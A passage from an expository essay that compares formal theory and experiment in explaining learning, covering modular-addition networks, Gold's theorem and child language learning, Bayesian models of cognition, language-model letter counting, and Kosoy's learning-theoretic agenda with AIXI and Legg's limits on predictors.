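Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into compact proofs of accuracy. Across 100 networks, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. The matrix explanation did not explain what the ReLUs do, so they got no useful guarantee from it either.

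The proofs are strong evidence for the new account when they succeed and weaker evidence against it when they fail. But many of the networks without a good guarantee visibly departed from the account, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. They moved the dispute forward by finding a structure that accounted for both sets of observations and then testing how much of each network it explained.

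### Why each unit has one frequency

None of this explains why training produces waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives them from a general principle. The margin is the right answer's lead in score over the best wrong answer, on the question where that lead is smallest. Larger weights make all the scores larger, so a fair comparison of margins fixes the total size of the weights. An earlier theorem shows that, with a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the weights that minimise the loss approach the largest possible margin.

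Morwani and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. For the question a + b, a single unit adds

(uₐ + v_b)² × w_c

to the score of answer c, where uₐ, v_b and w_c are weights. Expanding the square produces the term 2uₐv_b, the only one that depends on both numbers. Morwani and colleagues then split the unit's weights into waves. The right answer's average lead over the wrong ones turns out to depend on a sum over frequencies. Each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in u, v and w, provided the waves line up properly.

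Because three strengths are multiplied together, a unit's output is largest when it concentrates on one frequency. The limit on the size of the weights fixes the sum of the squared strengths. Dividing the weights equally among four frequencies halves every strength, so each product falls to an eighth of its single-frequency value, and the four products add up to half that value.

But the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, not the average one. In the example with modulus 7, the wrong answers score between −0.90 and 0.62 at any one frequency, but all score −0.50 when the scores for the three frequencies are added. A network with the largest margin therefore has single-frequency units at every frequency. Other networks can answer all the questions without such units, but their margins are smaller.

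The theorem requires a hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) units for a modulus of p, training on every question, and an unusual measure of weight size. In experiments that met these conditions, networks approached the predicted margin. With ReLUs and an ordinary weight penalty, about 90% of the strength in a typical unit's input weights was at one frequency. The theory fits the network that Nanda and colleagues studied less well, because that network used only five of the 56 distinct frequencies available with a modulus of 113.

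Morwani and colleagues also proved a corresponding result for permutations of five cards, in which each unit uses a single representation. The result supports what Chughtai and colleagues saw in the weights, but it doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices.

### How training selects the frequencies

A theorem about the best possible weights doesn't show that gradient descent will find them. *Grokking modular arithmetic* gives exact formulas for weights that solve the task and reports that training finds similar ones. Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, showed how to build complete solutions from partial ones, and about 95% of the solutions gradient descent found matched these constructions. He also showed that weight decay steers training towards simpler solutions and away from memorisation.

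Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, predicted the order in which a network learns frequencies. When the starting weights are very small, units produce almost no output while they turn towards a useful pattern. Then one group grows rapidly and the loss drops. The groups learn the strongest frequency in the input first, much as deep linear networks learn the strongest component first. Other things being equal, the minimum wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the minimum wait eight times as long. In a test with a modulus of 20 and three frequencies of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them in that order, and the predicted curves closely matched training.

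In the usual version of the task, the inputs are arbitrary symbols and all frequencies are equally strong. The random starting weights then determine which frequency each unit learns, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* for units that square their input. Each unit starts with a little of every frequency. The frequency whose input and output waves start out large and nearly aligned comes to dominate, because its growth accelerates fastest. Researchers can therefore predict a unit's eventual frequency from its starting weights.

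He and colleagues also worked out how the units combine. With many units spread evenly over all the frequencies, most of the errors cancel, but false peaks remain at twice each input number. For 5 + 4 with modulus 7, the relative scores are 2.5 for the correct answer (2), 0.75 each for 3 and 1 (the remainders of 10 and 8), and −1 for everything else. As the weights grow, the correct answer's lead widens, so the network assigns it almost all the probability.

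*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theories began by splitting the weights into waves, and so assumed that waves are the right way to describe the solution. The paper instead derives the waves from the statistics of the training questions. The same approach can also predict, before training begins, the structure of the weights for some other tasks, such as XOR (deciding whether exactly one of two statements is true).

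### What each method contributed

Reverse engineering showed that a transformer trained on modular addition uses trigonometry, and that the algorithm develops long before the test results improve. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain those findings, so they depended on reverse engineering to know what to derive. However, *Grokking modular arithmetic* used formal analysis to give exact weights in the same month that the reverse engineering paper by Nanda and colleagues appeared.

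Taking networks apart could not have proved that every solution with the largest margin uses single-frequency units, because researchers can inspect only the networks they have trained, and the rejected alternatives are never among them. Similarly, the theorem about margins could not have shown that a particular transformer uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, or that a small change to attention would replace the Clock algorithm with the Pizza algorithm.

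The main proofs by Morwani, Kunin, He and their colleagues cover networks trained on every possible question. They do not cover grokking, because there are no unseen questions on which to observe delayed generalisation. He and colleagues also use experiments to describe three stages of grokking, which differ from the earlier ones. In their network the weights were still growing when the test loss dropped, whereas in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights had by then been shrinking for thousands of epochs.

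Predicting when grokking will happen is also difficult. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) cites formulas for its timing in simplified models and recent work on how it depends on a network's capacity. Most such analyses assume that the network is large enough to memorise its training data. There is still no full explanation of the networks that do not arrange numbers in circles, or of about half of the permutation networks.

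### From modular addition to language models

Some of these findings reappear in language models not trained specifically to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports an algorithm similar to the Clock, but also cites work by Nikankin and colleagues that found a collection of heuristics instead. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours, rather than a separate 12-month clock. A theory of networks trained only on months would not have predicted this, because the mechanism depends on what else the model has learned.

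The proof about margins relies on the symmetry of modular addition, in which every number plays the same role. Dallas and Oakland don't play the same role in language, and nobody can list all the sentences in which they might appear. Most of what language models do also has no formula for the right answer, so a theorist lacks a precise statement of the task.

Mathematics helped the reverse engineers too, because they recognised waves as the natural way to describe addition on a circle. Networks trained to multiply and keep the remainder were harder to understand, because they seemed to use all frequencies at once, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, relabelled each number by its exponent and found that these networks were using the Clock as well. Under this relabelling, multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is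 the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, so their product leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. Nobody knows the corresponding relabelling for most concepts in a language model, so when researchers find no simple pattern there, they cannot tell whether the model lacks one or whether they are describing it in the wrong terms.

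## Explaining human thought from the problem it solves

Theorists could work out the best way to do modular addition without looking inside a network, because the task is exactly defined. Some psychologists and linguists study the mind in a similar way. They cannot measure the strengths of a brain's connections, but they can often define a problem that people have to solve, such as learning a language from overheard sentences, and ask what any solution would require. The best-known argument of this kind is about how children learn grammar.

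### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning a language from examples alone. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a simple version of the proof. A language here is a set of sentences. The learner hears sentences from the language one at a time, in any order and with any number of repetitions, but each must appear at least once. Nobody tells the learner that a sentence is wrong. After each sentence the learner guesses the language, and it succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess again. To learn a family of languages, it must succeed with every language in the family and every order of presentation.

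Take a family whose sentences are all strings of the letter a:

- L₁ contains only a.
- L₂ contains a and aa.
- L₃ contains a, aa and aaa, and so on without end.
- L∞ contains every string of a's.

No learner can learn this family, because a speaker can always find a way to fool it. The speaker repeats "a" until the learner guesses L₁, as it eventually must if it can learn L₁. The speaker then adds "aa" until the learner guesses L₂, adds "aaa" until it guesses L₃, and so on. If the learner makes every one of these guesses, it hears every string of a's, so the language is L∞, but it keeps changing its guess and never settles on L∞. If the learner never makes one of the guesses, say L₅, the speaker uses only the sentences of L₅ from then on, and the learner fails to learn L₅.

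Without L∞, the family would be easy to learn, because the learner could always guess the smallest language that contained everything it had heard. This strategy fails for L∞ because any finite collection of its sentences also fits one of the smaller languages. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is the general obstacle. A family is learnable in Gold's sense only if each of its languages has a finite set of sentences that rules out all the smaller languages inside that language.

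### The argument for innate grammar

Children seem to be in the position of Gold's learner. Adults seldom tell them that a sentence is ungrammatical, and children tend to ignore such corrections anyway. If a child learning English guessed a larger language, which had all the sentences of English plus others such as "Kicked Mary the boy", nothing the child heard would contradict that guess.

Many linguists and psychologists took Gold's theorem to show that children are born with knowledge of grammar. In Johnson's reconstruction of the argument, a child with no restrictions on which languages to consider would face a family like the one above, and could not learn it from examples alone. Children do learn their languages, so there must be restrictions. Since children need these restrictions so early, they must be innate.

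Johnson shows that several common objections to this argument misread the theorem. The theorem depends on how the languages in the family are related. The complexity of each language's rules, which one objection assumes is important, is irrelevant, since a learner that always guessed English would learn English perfectly. The proof also covers every possible learner, including those that prefer simple grammars or notice which sentences they never hear, so suggesting that children do these things does not answer the argument.

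Johnson's own objection is that Gold's definition of "learn" doesn't match what children do. Gold's learner has no deadline, while a child, by one estimate Johnson cites, acquires a language after hearing about 4.28 million sentences. With a deadline, even two languages can be impossible to learn in Gold's sense, because if they share a single sentence, the speaker can repeat it until the deadline and the learner can't tell which language it is. But Gold also requires the learner to succeed with every order of presentation, including orders that no child will ever encounter. Children can therefore learn languages that are unlearnable by Gold's standard. Johnson compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but makes no difference to people who use calculators.

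Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, doubts that Gold's theorem applies to human languages. Gold's original version concerns families that include every finite language. Some finite languages have no sentence shorter than the number of atoms in the universe, and no human could learn those. Clark also quotes a parallel from Geurts. Few people have been told that there are no three-legged animals, and nobody has observed it directly, yet most people know it and no one concludes that this knowledge is innate.

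### Learning from what nobody says

The proof depends on a speaker who chooses sentences to mislead the learner. Suppose instead that speakers of L∞ choose at random, saying "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, "aaa" an eighth of the time and so on. The chance that 100 sentences in a row contain nothing longer than "aaa" is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million. A learner who hears 100 such sentences can safely choose L₃ over L∞, because the absence of longer sentences is now evidence that the language does not allow them.

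Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. Each grammar gets a prior probability, which is lower for more complicated grammars. The learner multiplies it by the probability that the grammar would produce the sentences heard so far, and chooses the grammar with the highest result. Horning illustrates the method with ten strings, which have 32 letters in all:

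b, bb, aa, aba, baa, baba, abba, bbaa, aabb, bbaba

One grammar allows any string of a's and b's. Another allows only strings with an even number of a's, and all ten examples have an even number. Horning measures probabilities in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability.

| | Any string | Even number of a's |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the grammar | 15 | 23 |
| Bits for each letter | 2 | 1.58 |
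| Bits for all 32 letters | 64 | 50.7 |
| Total | 79 | 73.7 |

The stricter grammar is about 39 times as probable (Horning gets 44 because of rounding). It starts 8 bits behind because it is more complicated. But the permissive grammar has four options at each step, since it can add either letter and then stop or continue, while the stricter one has three, because it cannot stop after an odd number of a's. The stricter grammar therefore gains 0.42 bits with every letter and takes the lead after 20 letters, even though nobody has told the learner that "ab" is wrong.

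Horning proved that the chance of this method picking anything but the best grammar approaches zero as the number of examples grows. A poor prior only delays learning, as long as it gives the right grammar a probability above zero. His proof assumes that sentences are independent of one another, which is not true of conversation. Clark shows that similar results hold for dependent sentences if their long-run frequencies are stable, and that these results cover almost any family of languages that a computer could recognise. The learner does need some idea of how often to expect each sentence. In *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, it has a procedure for calculating the lowest probability that a sentence can have in a given language.

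### An ideal learner

In *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi (2007) remove nearly all the restrictions on what the language could be. They treat speech as a long string of 0s and 1s, and assume only that some computer program produces it using random coin tosses. Their ideal learner considers every possible program, gives a program of K bits a weight of 2^(−K), and combines the programs' predictions about what comes next.

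Since the true program is one of those the learner considers, the probability λ(x) that the learner gives to any stretch of speech x satisfies

λ(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x)

where K is the length of the true program and μ(x) is the true probability. The learner's probability can therefore never be more than 2^K times too low, however long the speech continues. A theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978 uses this to limit the learner's errors. For each new symbol, take the difference between the learner's probability and the true one, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over an endless stream of speech is at most

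(ln 2 / 2) K ≈ 0.35K

If K is 10,000 bits, the total is at most about 3,500. If errors of the same size kept recurring, their sum would eventually exceed that limit, so the learner's predictions must improve. For example, a learner that kept expecting "goed" as the past tense of "go" would keep making errors. After hearing "went" countless times, the learner can infer that people don't say "goed", because it would have turned up by now if they did. Gold's learner cannot safely make this inference, because the speaker might withhold "goed" until after a billion examples of "went".

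Chater and Vitányi also require less of the learner than Gold did. It has to predict what people say, but need not judge every possible sentence correctly. This seems reasonable, since two native speakers with slightly different rules will disagree about infinitely many sentences, most of which nobody will ever say. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) shows that a learner can also meet a stricter standard by identifying the exact probability distribution that the sentences come from.

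Chater and Vitányi point out that the ideal learner is not a realistic model of a child. No computer can carry out the learner's calculations exactly, and the learner may need unlimited speech. Their theorem shows only that speech contains enough information to learn from. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that restricting the speech in this way still does not make it feasible to learn every computable language. That is a fair limit on the theorem, but children need to learn only human languages, which may be much easier.

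Researchers have also tried more realistic versions. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) applies a learner that can consider any computation to the kinds of sentence structure that Noam Chomsky identified in the 1950s. It also describes earlier work that used transcripts from CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children, and replaced each word with its part of speech. A learner needed very little of this material to infer that the language needs a context-free grammar, in which phrases can contain other phrases.

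### What the theorems and language models show about children

Gold's theorem and the later positive results are compatible. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) notes that negative results often rely on unnatural samples of language designed to mislead the learner. If speech is more like a random sample, the theorem gives no reason to think that children need innate grammar. But the positive results don't show that children lack it, because a learner with unlimited time and data might succeed where a child would need help.

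Language models provide a different kind of evidence because they actually learn from finite data with finite computation. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi argued that they refute Chomsky's approach to language, since they learn to write grammatical sentences without any built-in grammar. They do show that a fairly general learning method can acquire a great deal of grammar from examples, but they usually have far more examples than a child. If the 4.28 million sentences in Johnson's estimate average ten words each, a child hears about 43 million words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, several thousand times as many.

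Other researchers have tried to close this gap through the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023 and limits models to 100 million words or fewer. The best entries have done well on tests of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. This weakens the argument that a child hears too little to learn grammar without innate knowledge of it. But these models often go through the same text many times, and a child does not hear every conversation repeatedly. Children also have the advantage of being able to see what people are talking about and ask for things.

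No learner can generalise from a finite number of sentences without favouring some languages over others, so children must have biases of some kind. Clark accepts this but denies that a bias has to be knowledge. A child may have a limited learning method, and human languages may be the ones that method can learn. How far these biases are specific to language is still an open question. Answering it takes evidence about what children hear, which mistakes they make and how they learn other things.

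### Predicting the future from the present

Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson proposed around 1990, predicts behaviour from the best solution to the problem a person faces. Many of these problems involve uncertainty, so the best solution often comes from Bayes' rule, as in Horning's method. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

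Suppose you meet a man of 75 and want to guess the age at which he will die. For simplicity, assume that 20% of men die at 60, 60% at 80 and 20% at 100. A man who lives to 80 spends 1/80 of his life at age 75, so the chance of meeting him at that age is 1/80.

| Age at death | Prior | Chance of meeting him at 75 | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 0.6 | 1/80 | 0.0075 | 79% |
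| 100 | 0.2 | 1/100 | 0.0020 | 21% |

The best single guess is 80. For a man of 40, the three probabilities are 26%, 58% and 16%, and the best guess is still 80.

Predicting a film's box-office takings requires a different rule. Many films earn a little and a few earn a great deal, so there is no typical amount to base a guess on. If takings follow a power law, the best guess for a film's total is a fixed multiple of what it has earned so far. A film that has made $40 million should therefore get a forecast ten times as high as one that has made $4 million.

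Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum used this contrast in an experiment they published in 2006. They asked people to predict, for example, how long a man would live given his current age, how much a film would earn given its takings so far, and how long a poem would be given the number of one of its lines. They calculated the best predictions from real statistics and compared them with people's median answers. The two were close for most questions, and people's answers followed a different pattern for lifespans than for takings, as the theory predicts. People did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, which they overestimated. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people had the right kind of distribution in mind but the wrong average.

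People could produce a match like this without carrying out a Bayesian calculation. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that the medians would look much the same if each person remembered only a few examples and applied a simple rule to them. Individual guesses would be poor, but their errors would average out across the group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's predictions reflect the statistics of the world, but much weaker evidence about how one person makes a prediction.

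### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

Critics of Bayesian psychology have made both of these points more generally. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that most of the explanation in such models comes from the hypotheses and priors the researcher chooses, and little from Bayes' rule. They also compared the most extreme Bayesian work to behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour without referring to anything inside the head. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories", because a researcher whose model fails can change the priors, or the assumptions about people's goals, until the model fits. They added that Bayesians rarely checked whether a simpler, non-Bayesian model would fit equally well.

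Bayesians replied to both papers. Nick Chater and colleagues said that few researchers held the extreme view that Jones and Love attacked. Griffiths, Chater and others told Bowers and Davis that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models, and that experiments can refute individual models but not the framework. They also denied claiming that people are optimal. They said they use the best solution as a starting point, and that departures from it show where something else needs explaining.

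Ku and colleagues take the same view of departures from the ideal. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Griffiths described in 2020, researchers use these departures to work out which mental shortcuts people might be taking. This partly answers the complaint that Bayesians ignore mechanism, though finding a plausible shortcut doesn't show that people use it.

The charge about priors is serious for some models but not others. In the prediction experiment, most of the priors came from records of films and lifespans, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not adjust those to fit people's answers. A prior inferred from the behaviour it is meant to explain deserves much less credit, unless it also predicts something new.

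### Broad categories before fine ones

Bayesian models of this kind do not explain how people acquire their knowledge. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli took up that question in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). Young children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before finer ones, such as between birds and fish. Earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had reproduced this pattern, but nobody had explained mathematically why it happened. Saxe and colleagues did so using the deep linear networks whose equations they had solved earlier.

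A small example shows how it works. The network has one input for each of four things and learns to produce their properties:

- A canary grows, moves and flies.
- A salmon grows, moves and swims.
- An oak grows, has roots and has bark.
- A rose grows, has roots and has petals.

The data split into components, and the network learns the strongest first. The table shows when each component is half learned if all start at 0.01. As before, τ is 1 divided by the learning rate.

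| Component | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.05τ |
| Animals or plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1.49τ |
| Canary or salmon, and oak or rose | 1 | 2.30τ |

The broad distinction is stronger because it involves all four things and the properties they share with their neighbours, while the difference between a canary and a salmon involves only those two things and the properties of flying and swimming. Nobody has to specify which categories are broad, because that follows from which properties occur together.

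The same network also makes temporary mistakes. At 1.8τ it has learned 75% of the difference between animals and plants but only 27% of the difference between a canary and a salmon. It therefore gives the canary a score of about 0.30 for swimming, when the correct score is 0 for a canary and 1 for a salmon. The canary's score starts near zero and returns to zero by the end. Children make similar mistakes, such as thinking that worms have bones. Depth explains the network's mistakes as well as the order in which it learns, because a network with a single layer of weights, starting from zero, learns the same fraction of every component at the same time and would never make them.

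This explains well why a learner with several layers would go from broad categories to fine ones, but it is less convincing as an account of what happens in a child's brain. The network receives each object as a separate, ready-made input, so it never has to recognise a canary by sight. It also receives a complete list of correct properties, whereas a child finds out a few at a time. A linear network cannot learn an exception that depends on a combination of features. Nonlinear networks show the same pattern, so we cannot infer from the order in which children learn which kind of network, if any, resembles a brain. A stronger test would measure how often particular children encounter particular things and properties, then use the theory to predict when each child will learn each distinction.

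### From next-word prediction to counting letters

Language models are in one way easier to study like this than people, because researchers know what problem the models were trained to solve. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues divide that problem into the training task, the training text and the model's architecture. They predicted that language models would do better when the right answer was a common piece of text. When GPT-4 was asked to count letters, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a less common number.

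Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose GPT-4 has only a rough estimate of the number of letters and must choose between 29 and 30. Its evidence favours the correct number by 2.6 to 1, but the prior probability of 30 is 12.6 times that of 29. When the answer is 30, the evidence and the prior agree, and the odds are 2.6 × 12.6, or about 33 to 1, in favour of the right answer. When the answer is 29, they conflict, and the odds are 12.6 to 2.6, or about 5 to 1, against the right answer. If GPT-4 picks each number as often as these odds suggest, it will be right 97% of the time when the answer is 30 and 17% of the time when it is 29.

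These figures match the results exactly, but that is no evidence for the explanation, because I chose the two numbers to fit the two results. Bowers and Davis object to this kind of fitting.

A real test would measure how often "29" and "30" occur in text, then use the ratio of their frequencies to predict the results for other pairs of numbers. McCoy and colleagues' original prediction is more persuasive because it was derived from the training task and held across several models and tasks.

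Researchers have also applied other tools from psychology to GPT-4. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave it prediction questions like those of Griffiths and Tenenbaum and inferred the priors implied by its answers. In another study, researchers checked whether its probability judgments were consistent. The probabilities of rain and no rain, for example, should add up to 1, so a model that gives them 0.7 and 0.4 is inconsistent. GPT-4 broke rules like this one systematically, in a pattern that resembled people's errors. Because GPT-4 learned from text written by people, the resemblance does not show that its errors and theirs have a common cause.

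Models newer than GPT-4 have had further training that rewards correct answers to reasoning problems. This changes the training task, so by McCoy and colleagues' reasoning the behaviour should change too. In 2024 they tested o1, an early OpenAI model of this kind. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. Current models can avoid the problem by writing a short program to count the letters, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to analyse weights. The 2023 figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model can count, and a prediction based only on next-word training would leave out much of what shaped it.

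## Whether either method could be enough alone

Predictions based on how GPT-4 was trained became less reliable once developers changed the training. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that experiments alone can't solve this kind of problem, because without an underlying theory it is very hard to be confident about how results will extend to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms. Before μP, for example, developers could measure the best learning rate for a small network but had no reliable way to work it out for a much wider one.

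Kosoy has two further reasons for wanting a theory. The first is that researchers could then prove that a particular AI design acts on human values, provided certain assumptions hold. Cryptographers already work this way. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't protect users with weak passwords, but engineers who have the proof know what they still need to check. For AI, she expects that checking the assumptions could take knowledge of physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. The second reason is that a theory would supply concepts that help people think more clearly even when they aren't calculating anything, as heat, work and entropy do for engines.

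Experiments are still needed. Kosoy thinks theory and experiment together can be extremely powerful for extrapolation, even when theory alone produces no numbers. Developers who use μP combine the two, taking the scaling rule from theory and the starting value from trial runs. Also, Kosoy's claim that theory is necessary is about making advanced AI safe. Someone who wants to find one fault in an existing model may not need theory.

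The theory she has in mind would cover all agents, including people. In an interview with Will Petillo, she says she does not focus on deep learning because nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works, and because future AI may use other algorithms. She hopes someone will find such an account and that she can then build it into her theory.

### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computation

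Kosoy starts from AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Like Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner, AIXI considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It discards programs that its observations contradict, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose only two programs are left, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. If the shorter program is right, button A always gives a reward of 1 and button B gives none. If the longer one is right, A gives none and B gives 5. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so AIXI presses B, although B will probably give no reward. If B gives none, AIXI rules out the longer program and presses A from then on. The full model also plans ahead, so it takes into account what it would learn from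 each press.

Shane Legg and Hutter later turned this idea into a measure of intelligence. They add up an agent's expected reward in every computable environment, weighting each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits needed to describe it. AIXI gets the highest possible score. Kosoy objects that the scores depend too much on the language used to describe the environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving the simple ones more weight.

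Kosoy lists computation among several gaps between AIXI and real agents. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out in general which other programs will ever produce an output. Limiting how long each program may run makes the calculation possible but usually still far too slow. Theorists have efficient methods for some simple worlds, such as those with few states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. But these methods require that the agent can recover from any mistake, and some real mistakes, such as stepping off a cliff, can't be undone.

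The truth may also be missing from the agent's hypotheses. An agent with limited computation can consider only hypotheses simple enough to work with, but the world contains other agents as complicated as the agent itself. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the calculation never ends.

Bayes' rule can go badly wrong when none of the hypotheses a learner considers is true. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time, but the results alternate between heads and tails. The probability of a head followed by a tail is 0.24 for the first coin and 0.09 for the second. After 20 tosses, the learner favours the first coin by about 18,000 to 1, so it is almost certain of a false hypothesis. It will also predict heads every time and be wrong on half the tosses, although a child could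 spot the pattern and predict every toss correctly.

Kosoy says theorists understand this problem fairly well for learners that only make predictions, but much less well for agents whose actions affect what happens next. Her approach, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, such as "every second coin toss is tails". The agent then plans for the worst case in the part the hypothesis leaves open.

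### Legg's limit on simple predictors

Kosoy acknowledges that most of the work remains, but says she has met no obstacle that casts doubt on the whole programme. A theorem in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) might look like one. Legg asked whether a simple program that computers can run could match the generality of the ideal learner.

Legg considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that receives the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it out. He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

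For any given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the earlier symbols. Suppose the predictor starts with 0 and afterwards repeats the last symbol. The first symbol is then 1, so the predictor next predicts 1 and the second symbol is 0. Continuing in this way gives 101010...

A program can generate the defeating sequence using only a copy of the predictor and some fixed instructions. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50, the sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. So no predictor of 1,000 bits or fewer can learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,050 bits.

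Legg also proved that, beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians cannot identify such predictors. Suppose someone could prove that a certain program learns every sequence of complexity up to a million. A search program could then go through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. Apart from the rules of proof, the search program would need only the number one million, which takes about 30 bits. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the first theorem, because that theorem requires a complexity of about a million. Legg estimated that this limit would typically appear at around 1,000 bits, and concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

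These theorems limit theory less than that conclusion suggests. The sequences that require a complicated predictor are practically impossible to compute. Legg showed that one short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program writes the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. For 100 symbols, that allows more than 10³⁰ steps, and it seems unlikely that speech or photographs need more. But this predictor would be far too slow to use, and a version of the theorem holds for complexity measures that include computing time, so in practice a predictor's speed is a more serious limit than its length.

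The theorem also concerns the predictor's complexity before it has seen any data. A short training program can produce a network with billions of weights, because most of the information in them comes from the examples. So the theorem doesn't show that trained networks must be complicated, or that people couldn't understand a long program if it were well organised. And nobody needs a learner that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity, so a simple theory of learning in a world like ours is still possible.

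### What the data have to supply

The no-free-lunch theorem explains why the qualification "in a world like ours" is needed. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. Suppose a learner has to label each combination 0 or 1 and has seen the correct labels for six of them. If every labelling is equally likely, there are four equally likely ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the fourth, so it averages 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Any method that beats chance on some labellings must do worse than chance on others.

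Learning can therefore work only if some patterns are more common in the world than others and the learner is biased towards the common ones. Simon and colleagues list patterns common in natural data. In most languages, for example, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about ten times as often as the hundredth. Images and sounds also follow power laws, and images and text often consist of parts made of smaller parts.

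Some people conclude that the missing theory is a theory of data. They are responding to a puzzle Kosoy described to Petillo, which is that theorists can prove one network sometimes cannot feasibly learn what another computes, yet networks succeed on many real problems. Presumably the real world has some property that makes their success possible, but nobody can describe it mathematically.

Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. The experiments on random labels and lazy training support this view, since changing either the data or the training alone spoiled a network's accuracy on new images. Simon and colleagues also note that models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics, so a useful theory of data may not have to describe everything in the data.

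### Minsky and Wolfram on simple explanations

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, doubted that intelligence had a simple explanation. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a collection of many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. He thought the power of intelligence came from their diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle".

The success of deep learning counts against Minsky's view of learning, because developers now train models on language, images and many other kinds of data in much the same way. But he may still be right about what learning produces. Even small networks trained on modular addition use at least two algorithms, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A single law of learning might explain how such variety arises without describing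 any of the algorithms learned.

Stephen Wolfram's doubts come from what he calls computational irreducibility. He argues that some systems have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Gradient descent on the parabola 3w² − 4w + 5 has a shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.4, so the distance after ten steps is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, times the starting distance.

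Wolfram's favourite contrast is Rule 30, which repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. Each cell takes its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, much of the pattern soon looks random, and Wolfram conjectured that there is no quick way to predict it. In a 2024 essay on machine learning, he suggested that training picks out complicated computations that happen to work, as someone might build a wall from rocks that happen to fit. If so, there may be no simple account of how a trained network works.

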